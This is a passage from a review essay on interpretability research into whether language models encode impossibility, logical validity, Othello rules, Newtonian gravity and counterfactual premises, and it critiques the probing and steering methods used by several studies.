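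The label "inconceivable" also needs care. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, asked people about sentences from five collections of supposedly unacceptable sentences. People judged most of them to be at most anomalous, meaning that they could make sense in the right context, and only a few to be truly nonsensical. Language models were good at inventing such contexts. For example, chilling a drink using yesterday would be ordinary if "Yesterday" were a brand of freezer. So a vector for inconceivable events may track how much a sentence depends on context to make sense, rather than whether it could be true in any world.

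### Does the model use the vectors?

Lepori and colleagues also tried steering, which they call preliminary. They wrote 30 beginnings of sentences and had Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B complete them. While a model was writing, they added five times a modal difference vector to the hidden state of every token at the chosen layer. They had also tried a factor of three, but the completions looked better with five. Some of the results:

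| Steered towards | Gemma: "Someone fed the child with a …" | Llama: "Someone hit the ball with a …" |
|---|---|---|
| (no steering) | spoon, bottle of milk, syringe | bat, golf club, racquet |
| Improbable | bowl of soup, baby bottle, pizza | golf club, bat, baseball bat |
| Impossible | song, video game, snake | stick, boat, golf course |
| Inconceivable | smile, team, good thing | hammer, bat, club |

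Steering the models towards impossible or inconceivable events sometimes produced possible ones. Feeding a child with a video game is impossible, but when Llama was steered towards the inconceivable, it wrote about hitting a ball with a hammer, which anyone can do. When Gemma was steered towards the impossible and had to complete a sentence about what someone measured the furniture with, its first completion was "laser", a common measuring tool. Some completions also contained stray pieces of web-page code.

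As a more objective measure, the researchers computed how surprising the steered completions were to the same model without steering. In both models, surprisal was generally lowest without steering and rose from the improbable vector to the impossible and then the inconceivable one. Unfortunately, the vectors were supposed to improve on surprisal. Any large disturbance will make a model write less predictable text, and the researchers did not compare the vectors with random changes of the same size. The vectors may also differ in length. If inconceivable sentences lie further from the probable ones, on average, than improbable sentences do, then five times the inconceivable vector is a bigger push, and that alone could make the completions stranger.

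The steering experiment used only vectors that start from the probable category, so it does not test the vector that separates improbable from impossible events. A better experiment would ask a model whether an event could happen, move the hidden state along that vector, and check whether the answer changes while answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

The vectors in larger models meet the first of the three grades of evidence that a model represents something, since the categories are decodable and the swapped sentences rule out mere word counts for at least one of them. They partly meet the second, which requires the code to be general. Lepori and colleagues did not test negation, or whether an event stays impossible when an irrelevant detail is added, such as a light shower. A vector that reacts to drinks and fire occurring together might classify "Nobody has ever chilled a drink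 using fire" as impossible, even though the sentence is true. Whether the vectors meet the third grade, causal use, remains open.

Lepori described the results as evidence that models "have encoded something like the causal constraints of the real world". The qualifier "something like" matters because a model that represents cooling a drink with snow differently from cooling it with fire matches a causal constraint, but could do so without encoding why fire does not cool drinks.

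### Falsehood against impossibility

Sentences that begin with "Someone" also make impossibility hard to distinguish from falsehood. "Someone chilled a drink using snow" is true if anybody has ever done it, and somebody surely has. "Someone chilled a drink using fire" is false. Read this way, nearly all the probable and improbable sentences are true and all the impossible ones are false, so a truth direction could separate them without encoding anything about possibility. Lepori and colleagues did not compare their vectors with truth directions. Researchers would need statements that are false but possible to tell whether the vectors encode impossibility or only falsehood.

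Lee's study of Gemma 3 4B doesn't contain a set of such statements. It compares coherent statements with several kinds of philosophically problematic ones. Its 85 prompts include 24 contradictions, such as an object that is at once red all over and not red; 32 paradoxes, such as "This sentence is false"; and 12 conceptual puzzles that Lee labelled underdetermined, such as a ship that is supposedly still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced. Replacing every plank is possible, and the puzzle is only about what to call the result. So the probe would not be a probe for impossibility even if the coherent statements had not all been controls.

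Gemma's own answers also distinguished poorly between the categories. Given four labels to choose from, it labelled 47 of the 85 prompts correctly. It answered "paradox" 58 times, including for 31 of the 32 paradoxes, but also for half of the contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls. When Lee merged the three labels for problematic statements into one, the answers had a balanced accuracy of 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the probe. The hidden states may therefore contain somewhat more information about coherence than the answers do. Lee thinks the model detects that a statement is hard to interpret coherently more readily than it detects why.

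Lee does not think the experiment justifies saying that the model represents impossibility. The probe meets at most the first of the three grades of evidence. It worked on families it was not trained on, but Lee did not test it on a different dataset or intervene on the hidden states. So neither study shows that a model encodes impossibility separately from falsehood.

Adding false but possible statements would help, although false statements also differ in ways other than possibility. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) includes a probe that separates falsehoods people believed in some past era from falsehoods they did not. The probe's direction is nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. Models evidently encode how believable a falsehood is, or something close to it. A flat earth is more believable than a square circle, so a probe that separated the two might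 be detecting only the difference in believability.

### When logic and fact share a code

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) makes this kind of comparison for logical arguments. An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion is false, so judging validity means judging a kind of logical impossibility. The paper uses 1,280 short arguments in which validity and the truth of the conclusion vary independently. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, though its conclusion is false.

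Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, correctly classified 100% of valid arguments when the conclusion was true, but 61% when it was false. For invalid arguments, it was correct 98% of the time when the conclusion was false and 68% when it was true. Averaging the two gaps gives a bias of about 0.35, where 0 means the truth of the conclusion makes no difference.

The researchers computed one difference-of-means direction for each model's judgements of validity and another for its judgements of truth. In the two models they describe in most detail, the cosine similarity between these directions was 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two control directions, for whether a request is harmful and for whether one category includes another, had cosine similarities with the validity direction between −0.17 and 0.13. So the overlap between validity and truth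 does not arise just because both tasks have two possible answers.

Steering experiments support a causal role for the validity direction. Adding or subtracting it in late layers reversed nearly all of Qwen2.5-32B's judgements of validity. In some late layers, steering with the truth direction also reversed many judgements of validity, and steering with the validity direction reversed many judgements of truth. Across ten models, those with more similar validity and truth directions tended to be more biased. The causal evidence is much stronger here than for modal difference vectors.

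Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training text, where people rarely write out valid arguments from false premises. The overlap doesn't prevent a model from separating validity from truth. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the bias fell from 0.35 to 0.10, although across the models the two directions remained about as similar as before. The researchers also reduced the bias without written reasoning by subtracting the average hidden state on the truth task from the average on the validity task and adding 1.5 times the difference at one layer. The bias fell to 0.07, and accuracy rose slightly.

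The overlap between the truth and validity directions may not extend to single statements, such as one about a square circle, because the validity direction concerns how a conclusion relates to its premises. Also, some of the false conclusions in the arguments could hardly have been true, such as "Some dogs are cats" and "No dogs are canines". The "truth" direction may therefore partly represent possibility, which may explain some of its overlap with validity.

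### One code or several?

A single code for impossibility would have to cover physical impossibilities such as chilling a drink with fire, biological ones such as a person being born with wings, and contradictions such as a square circle. The first two kinds have something in common in larger models, since vectors built from physical impossibilities also helped with biological ones. However, as with truth, a direction that works for both may be the sum of two separate codes. It could also represent unheard-of events rather than impossibility.

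Larger models may represent inconceivable events in a more unified way, since one vector covered both the abstract and the lifeless misfits in larger models but not in smaller ones. But the larger models don't place all events on a single scale from ordinary to absurd. When Lepori and colleagues left out any of the three scores, their predictions of how people sort events into the four categories got clearly worse. Two scores were enough for simpler choices, such as possible or impossible.

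There is little evidence about whether models encode logical impossibility. Lee looked for the four labels with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Each entry, called a feature, is meant to stand for one recognisable property. The autoencoder turned Gemma's 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features, of which about 11 were active for a typical prompt. The features that best matched the labels were narrow or unspecific. One was active for 9% of the paradoxes and nothing else, and another for 25% of the paradoxes and 6% to 8% of the other kinds. Lee chose these features using the same 85 prompts that the percentages describe, so the percentages may overstate how well the features match the labels.

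Hardy and Padó (2026) report a similar result for grammatical errors in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*. They also used sparse autoencoders and found no features consistently shared by all the kinds of violation they examined. Sparse autoencoders can split one property across many features, so this result does not rule out a common direction, though it gives no reason to expect one.

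A simple experiment would help most. Researchers could build a vector from sentences about drinks chilled with fire, apply it to sentences about square circles, and then do the reverse, including false but possible statements and odd but possible events in the tests. They could then erase the model's representation of one kind of impossibility and check whether the other can still be decoded, as Ying and colleagues did with kinds of truth. It would also help to test violations that differ in degree. People think that conjuring a frog out of nothing would take a harder spell than teleporting one, although both are impossible and neither is much odder to read about. If a model's representation ranked the two spells as people do, wording alone could not easily explain it.

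## Do models learn the rules and physical laws behind the sequences they predict?

Games and simulated physics make cleaner tests than sentences about drinks and fire, because the rules of a board game determine which moves are possible and a physical law determines where a planet will be next. Researchers have therefore trained networks on sequences of moves or positions and looked for a world model, an internal representation of a domain's states and the rules that govern how they change. Chomsky and colleagues argue that machine learning does not posit such rules.

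Networks trained to predict sequences learn some of the underlying rules, but less than their predictions suggest. Networks trained on the game of Othello encode the board and use it to choose legal moves, but they seem to rely mostly on the information that matters for the next move. A network trained on planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly but did not generalise according to Newton's law of gravity. Most of these networks are small transformers, the same design as nearly all current language models, but they were not trained on text. There is much less evidence about language models trained on ordinary writing.

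### Legal moves in Othello

In Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs of their own colour on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if the new disc traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) treated each game of Othello as a sentence and each of the 60 playable squares as a word (the four central squares are filled from the start). The researchers trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. The training data contained only the moves, not the board or the rules. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers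 trained another copy without any games that open on C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

Othello-GPT can show only a limited amount about possibility because it was trained on random games, from which a network can learn which moves are possible without having to separate the impossible from the improbable. Every legal move is equally likely and every illegal one has a probability of zero, so the games contain nothing like chilling a drink with snow, which is unlikely but possible. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games, in which legal but foolish moves are rare. Its error rate was 5.17%, though much of the difference from the network trained on random games may come from the smaller number of games.

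To test whether the model represented the board, they then trained probes to predict from a hidden state whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, but small neural networks used as probes were wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about at least 25% of squares when applied to an untrained network, so the low error was not due to the probes alone.

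To test whether Othello-GPT uses this information, the researchers stopped it partway through a game and changed one disc. They adjusted the final hidden state in small steps until the probe's output changed to the new colour, repeated this at each later layer, and let the network predict the next move. If the altered board had eight legal moves, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. The network averaged 2.68 such errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

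The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most impressive result because the network can't have learned the right moves for these boards from examples. It must have combined the altered disc with something that works like the rules.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Suppose one number in the hidden state is positive for "mine" and negative for "yours". A positive number then means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's turns. A linear probe can't use this number to identify black discs because it gives the number the same weight on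 every turn. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty".

Editing the board also became simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden states left 0.10 errors per case, and adding the "empty" direction, which removes a disc from the board, left 0.02. These experiments show that a probe may fail because researchers have sorted the cases into categories the network doesn't use. Negative results from probes, including the scarce evidence for a code for logical impossibility, therefore call for caution.

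These experiments are now the standard background to research on world models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that they too learned the layout of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the accepted account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

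That account is incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move on, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the board right. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut that ignores much of the board would often be enough. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its late-game predictions as intended, with an average of 0.11 errors per case. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

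Most of this research concerns the state of the board, but Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for a representation of whether a move is legal. They gave Othello-GPT pairs of games that were identical except for the last move, which was legal in one and illegal in the other, and trained linear probes on the hidden state at that move. The probes distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. Another probe sorted the moves into legal ones and three kinds of violation: placing a disc on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and making a move that only the opponent could have made. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

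Illegal moves never occurred in training, so a probe might detect only the network's reaction to any input it has never seen. That does not as easily explain why the hidden states also indicate which rule a move broke. But Cao and colleagues did not intervene on these states, so they have shown that the network encodes legality, not that it uses this information. Of 1,000 complete games the network generated, 115 contained an illegal move.

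A single network can also learn conflicting rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The networks represented the board in largely the same way for both games, since directions from a probe for one game could edit the board representation in the other nearly as well as that game's own directions. The networks separately represented which game was in progress, and steering this representation changed which rules they applied to openings that fit both games. Such a network has learned two incompatible sets of rules, but each still excludes many moves, so Chomsky's complaint about a theory on which "anything goes" does not describe it well.

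### Generalising from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a trained network generalises when it learns something new from a few examples, rather than probing its hidden states to see what it encodes. A physicist who knows Newton's laws needs only a few measurements to draw conclusions about a new planet. Similarly, a network with a world model of Othello should generalise from one game to another based on the state of the board.

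Their method, the inductive bias probe, works as follows for Othello. Two sequences of moves are in the same state if they lead to the same board. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences, which means that they continue its training on this new task. They then record the copy's predictions for other sequences. They do this 100 times with new labels and calculate two quantities:

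respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

The method measures whether the predictions are similar for move sequences that lead to the same board and different for sequences that lead to different boards. It does not measure accuracy, because there is no right answer for a board that was not among the 100 examples.

In a small invented example, sequences A1 and A2 lead to board A, while B1 and B2 lead to board B. Each row represents a separately fine-tuned copy of the model.

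| Labels of A and B | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two pairs of sequences share a board, which gives eight comparisons over the four rows. The predictions match in six of them, so the value for respecting state is 0.75. The predictions differ in eight of the 16 comparisons between different boards, so the value for distinguishing state is 0.5.

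That 0.5 is the best possible score, because random labels give A and B the same label half the time, so even a perfect learner would differ on only half of the comparisons. Coin flips would also score 0.5 on both measures, and a network that always predicted 1 would score 1 for respecting state and 0 for distinguishing it. Both measures are therefore necessary, and their raw values are hard to interpret. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 corresponds to an uninformative model. (One sentence in their appendix has the scale backwards, but the results table and its caption are clear.) In the example, a suitable rescaling would turn 0.75 into 0.5 for respecting state and 0.5 into 1 for distinguishing it, so a reported score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of predictions matched.

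The researchers also had to guard against a shortcut. In ordinary games, two sequences that lead to the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network that recorded only which moves had been played would score well. They therefore used 210 ten-move openings that all contain the same moves in different orders. They tested five kinds of network, each with and without earlier training on 20 million Othello games.

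| Network | Respecting state: untrained | Respecting state: trained | Distinguishing state: untrained | Distinguishing state: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

After training on Othello, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, and the other networks did nearly as well. But the training did not make the transformer more likely to treat two sequences alike when they lead to the same board, and it made all five networks worse at distinguishing different boards.

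Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by which moves are legal next. Two boards can have different discs but the same legal next moves. On the score for distinguishing states, the transformer got 0.46 on pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different ones. All five networks showed such a gap. The researchers also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Even when the output board was wrong, it often had exactly the right set of legal moves. The networks seem to track which moves are legal next without relying on the full board state that makes them legal.

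This is only a tendency, since a score of 0.46 means the transformer still distinguished many boards with the same legal moves. It is also consistent with the edits of Li and Nanda. Hidden states carry information besides the board, such as which move came last, and fine-tuning on only 100 randomly labelled examples can easily pick up on that instead. A mediocre score means the board does not dominate how the network generalises, but the network may still encode the board and use it to find legal moves.

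Vafa and colleagues' own data include some evidence of this. They also fine-tuned the networks on tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which colour has more discs. The transformer trained on Othello judged this correctly 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. So what it had learned about Othello helped it answer questions about the board that don't involve legal moves.

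### Why a network might keep less than the whole state

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, offer an explanation of why some networks represent a state that researchers can edit and others do not. It rests on the idea of a causal state, the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state when

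P(future | x) = P(future | x′).

Training a network to predict does not reward it for distinguishing two histories that meet this condition, even if a human observer would describe them differently.

They tested this by changing the rules of Othello and training a new network on each version. In two versions, a player may place a disc next to any disc of the same colour, including diagonally. In two versions, trapped discs keep their colour.

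| Placement | Do discs change colour? | Decoding score | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 0.98 | +0.82 |
| Next to own colour | yes | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Next to own colour | no | 0.99 | −0.23 |
| Ordinary | no | 1.00 | −0.95 |

The decoding score is 1 when a linear probe reads the board perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always guessing each square's most common content. The edit score is +1 if the network's predictions fit the edited board and −1 if they still fit the original one.

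In the last version, a given square always receives the same colour, so every game fills in the same chequered pattern in a different order. A probe can read the board perfectly, even from an untrained network, because the positions of the discs determine their colours. But the network doesn't need to represent colour separately to predict the next move, and editing the colour has no effect. A probe can therefore be perfectly accurate without showing what a network uses.

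The causal state does not by itself explain why Vafa's networks grouped boards by their legal moves. Boards that have the same legal next moves usually allow different moves later, so a complete summary of the past would have to distinguish them. But a transformer doesn't need a complete summary at any step, because it can use the whole list of moves each time it makes a prediction and compute what that prediction requires.

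### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of force. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn that law. Their test is close to Chomsky's own example of a falling apple, since the same law explains both the apple's fall and the planets' orbits.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and wrote the planets' positions as sequences totaling 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (an R² of 1 is perfect). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

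For the inductive bias probe, the state consisted of the masses and each planet's relative position and velocity. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the network on simple functions of that state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which according to Newton is

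F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. The predicted forces were poor, even for our own solar system. With training examples from about 10,000 solar systems, the researchers then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. They applied it to the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems.

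| Sample | Best formula for the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three do not include distance. The search program was able to find the law. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple statistical method the true masses and positions, the program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

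They conclude that the transformer generalises as if it constructed a different law for each sample. This is slightly misleading, because the five samples came at random from the same test data and the same fine-tuned network. If the network had applied one wrong law throughout, all five searches should have found roughly that law. More likely, no short formula describes its predictions, and the program returned whatever happened to fit each sample best. The negative result stands, but the five formulas are not laws of gravity that the network learned.

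A light planet follows the same orbit whatever its mass, so positions alone do not determine its mass or the force on it. Vafa and colleagues largely dealt with this possible objection by including two true forces from every test system in the training data. The masses do not change within a system, so the network needed only to learn how force varies with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other. This time the formula was m₁/eʳ, in which force at least weakens with distance, but which is still not Newton's law.

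Even systems designed to plan with a world model can also perform well when that model is inaccurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied programs that control simulated devices such as a pendulum and predict how their own hidden states will change after each action. Some earned high rewards even though these predictions went wrong within a few steps, because other parts of the program compensated. None of these programs processes language.

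### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the orbit network failed because of three problems with how Vafa's team had set it up.

The first was that its tokens divided space too finely. Vafa and colleagues had split each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. Each bin started with its own random list of numbers, so the network had no initial information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that, in the trained network, the best linear direction for a coordinate had an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit ended up in four blurry clusters. A network that encodes positions inaccurately will have difficulty with any law that depends on distance.

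They examined the effect of bin size by training small networks on simple waves. With D training tokens and V bins, they found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33).

Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and compensating for it takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using fewer bins helps, and so does using the coordinates themselves as inputs, without bins.

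But with continuous coordinates, small errors built up when the network used its own predictions as inputs, and the planet soon crashed into the sun or flew away. The researchers solved this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the network learned to cope with inaccurate inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins.

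Even then, the network fitted ellipses instead of computing forces. The remaining problem was that it could see too much of the past. In Newtonian mechanics, two successive positions are enough to predict the next one if the strength of the sun's pull is known. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt².

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and a(t) is its acceleration due to the sun's gravity. A network that sees only two positions has to compute something equivalent to a(t), while one that sees 100 can fit an ellipse through them and follow the curve.

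Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to read both kinds of quantity from the hidden states and reported the R² at the best layer.

| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the longer context also made more accurate predictions. Training for accuracy alone therefore favours Kepler's approach, so the researchers had to restrict the network to get Newton's.

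The reply makes it plausible that the original setup was unfavourable, but it does not show that a better setup would pass the original test. Vafa and colleagues tested how a network generalises after fine-tuning, whereas Liu and colleagues tested what linear probes can read from its hidden states. Othello-GPT and similar models suggest that a network can pass the linear-probe test and fail the fine-tuning test. Liu and colleagues also simulated a simpler world, in which every sun had the same pull, while the suns in the earlier data differed in mass by a factor of up to ten. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so a network would need at least three when the sun's mass is unknown.

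This may give some support to Chomsky and colleagues, who stress the limits on what humans can conjecture, since a network came closer to an explanation when researchers limited what it could use. But the limit, a short memory, was very general and gave the network no information about gravity. The network learned the rest from ordinary training on positions. So the result counts against the idea that networks of this kind cannot encode a physical law.

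Brodjian and colleagues found something similar in a simulated world of two moving discs, where a network received pictures taken from only one side. Probes could read the discs' positions from the hidden states, but steering along the probes' directions did little to change the network's predicted next picture as intended. The researchers then trained a network to predict the next picture as seen from a viewpoint that was given only after the network had processed the earlier pictures. In one version of this world, the edit score for a linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The improvement disappeared when the network could access the earlier pictures again after receiving the viewpoint. In both experiments, networks encoded something closer to the underlying state when they could not return to earlier inputs.

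### Physics in pretrained language models

Unlike the orbit network, language models have been trained on physics textbooks. In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues describe a small test of three commercial models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 successive positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, and asked for the values at the rest. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun, but called the force values "outcomes" and did not mention force. Most predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from any model's predictions.

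The task was solvable, as the published example shows. The planet is at (−26.06, −7.01), with an outcome of 0.0000290767. Its squared distance from the sun is 728.26, and the outcome times the squared distance is 0.0212. Three time steps later, this product is again 0.0212. Anyone who tried the inverse-square law would have noticed this and could have filled in every missing value by dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance.

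The models evidently did not make that connection reliably, although they could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. Their failure to use the law is weak evidence about what their hidden states encoded. The researchers couldn't fine-tune these models, so they didn't run the full inductive bias probe on them. The result also doesn't establish a limit on language models in general, because five solar systems are a small sample and the models of late 2026 are far more capable.

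In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked inside a language model while it predicted physical motion. They used Qwen3-14B, an open model that Alibaba had trained on text, without training it further. They simulated three masses joined in a row by two springs, then wrote a prompt that described the system and listed the positions as numbers. At each step, the model received the true positions of two masses and had to predict the position of the third. Its predictions became more accurate as the number of earlier time steps in the prompt rose from 32 to 512.

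The researchers then recorded the hidden state just before the model wrote each prediction and calculated how strongly each number in it correlated with the system's energy. The strongest correlations were well above those for random values on the same scale. The correlations were highest in the middle layers for both kinetic energy, which depends on speed, and potential energy, which depends on how far the springs are stretched or compressed. They also became stronger with longer prompts. In a comparison of models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the difference between kinetic and potential energy correlated more strongly with the hidden states of the larger models.

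The prompt never listed any energies, so the model can't have copied them. But energy is closely tied to simpler features of the numbers. In a given system, wider swings mean more energy, and kinetic energy is high when successive positions are far apart. A hidden state that encoded only how much the numbers had been changing would therefore also correlate with energy. The random values are too weak a control to rule this out. A better control would be a series of numbers that varies just as much but follows no physical law.

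Song and colleagues also estimated whether the model uses these parts of its hidden states. For each number in a hidden state, they calculated how sensitive the predicted digits were to a small change in that number, then multiplied the sensitivity by the number itself. In successful predictions, the numbers that correlated more strongly with energy also tended to have more influence in the middle layers. This pattern did not appear for the position of the third mass or in failed predictions. The results are some evidence that the model uses these parts, but in most of the failed predictions it wrote nearly the same value over and over, so they are an unusual comparison group.

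The researchers did not change the hidden states in this experiment, and they thought it was unclear how to construct a direction that would steer a model along a physical quantity such as energy. If someone finds one, they could test it by raising the encoded energy. The model should then predict wider swings at the right frequency, which a random change of the same size should not produce.

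## Can models represent and reason about worlds whose rules differ from ours?

Chomsky and colleagues used the example of an apple that would not have fallen without gravity. Questions about real apples are a poor test of whether a model can reason this way, because text about the real world already contains the answers. Questions about a world with different laws are harder to answer from memory. For example, if a push produced speed instead of acceleration, a ball released by a running child would drop straight down, but a model that only repeats what it has read about falling balls would predict a curved path. To answer correctly, a model has to judge what is possible relative to the stipulated rules and keep those rules separate from the real ones.

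The method comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), in which Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave language models familiar tasks under unfamiliar conventions. One task was arithmetic in base nine, where 27 + 62 = 100, but a model that recites base-ten arithmetic will answer 89.

Models in 2026 can often reason correctly from strange rules if the prompt states the rules and the model can write out its reasoning. They are much less reliable when they must discover the rules by experiment. Researchers know very little about how the models' hidden states separate a stipulated world from the real one, because the relevant experiments used small models and mostly ordinary premises.

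### Premises that shift a truth direction

A stipulation is a sentence in the model's prompt, so it should change how the model encodes the sentences that follow. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with truth directions in versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Each prompt contained one or more premises and a hypothesis. In one dataset, the sentences described a picture that the model was not given. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" supported "The children are wet". The other dataset used school science. For example, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere supports the hypothesis that its days are shortest in December and contradicts the hypothesis that they are shortest in June.

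The prompt labeled each premise as correct or incorrect. The table gives the average probability of truth that a logistic probe of Llama 2 7B assigned to the hypotheses. The probe was trained on prompts without premises.

| Premise | Science, supported | Science, contradicted | Picture, supported | Picture, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
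| Called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

When the prompt called a premise correct, the probe's score for the hypothesis moved in the right direction. The last row, where the prompt called a supporting premise incorrect, matters more for counterfactuals, because they ask a model to suspend something. If the model had followed the prompt, the score should have been 0.50 or lower. In the science data, the denial weakened the premise's effect but did not remove it. In the picture data, scores for hypotheses such as "The children are wet" rose about as much after a denial as after an assertion, as if the probe had responded mainly to the two sentences being about the same thing. However, the picture data have a known flaw that lets a classifier often guess the label from the hypothesis alone, and Schouten and colleagues suspect that this probe partly relied on such cues.

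The probe's output for a hypothesis also shifted when the researchers replaced the science premises with unrelated ones or random characters, typically about as far as it had with the real premises. This measure ignores the direction of a shift, so the shifts need not have favoured either answer. Probes trained on prompts that included premises did better, but irrelevant text still had roughly half the effect of relevant text.

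Post-training may help models follow counterfactuals, which requires representing a premise as true even when the model would otherwise represent it as false. The later layers of instruction-tuned OLMo were more sensitive than those of the base model to whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. Schouten and colleagues take this to mean that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent the prompt's claims as true, even when they conflict with what it would otherwise represent.

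The researchers also took premises that the prompt had called correct and pushed their hidden states towards "false" along the truth direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B. Measured along the same direction, hypotheses that the premises supported then became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and hypotheses that they contradicted became more probable. So the encoded truth of one sentence partly determines the encoded truth of the next, which a model would need to work out the consequences of a stipulation. But the researchers measured the effect with the probe, not in the model's answers, and none of their premises changed a law of nature. A closer test would begin a prompt with "Fire cools whatever it touches" and check whether the representation of "Someone chilled a drink using fire" moves along both the truth direction and the vectors that separate impossible events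 from improbable ones.

### Who developed the iPhone?

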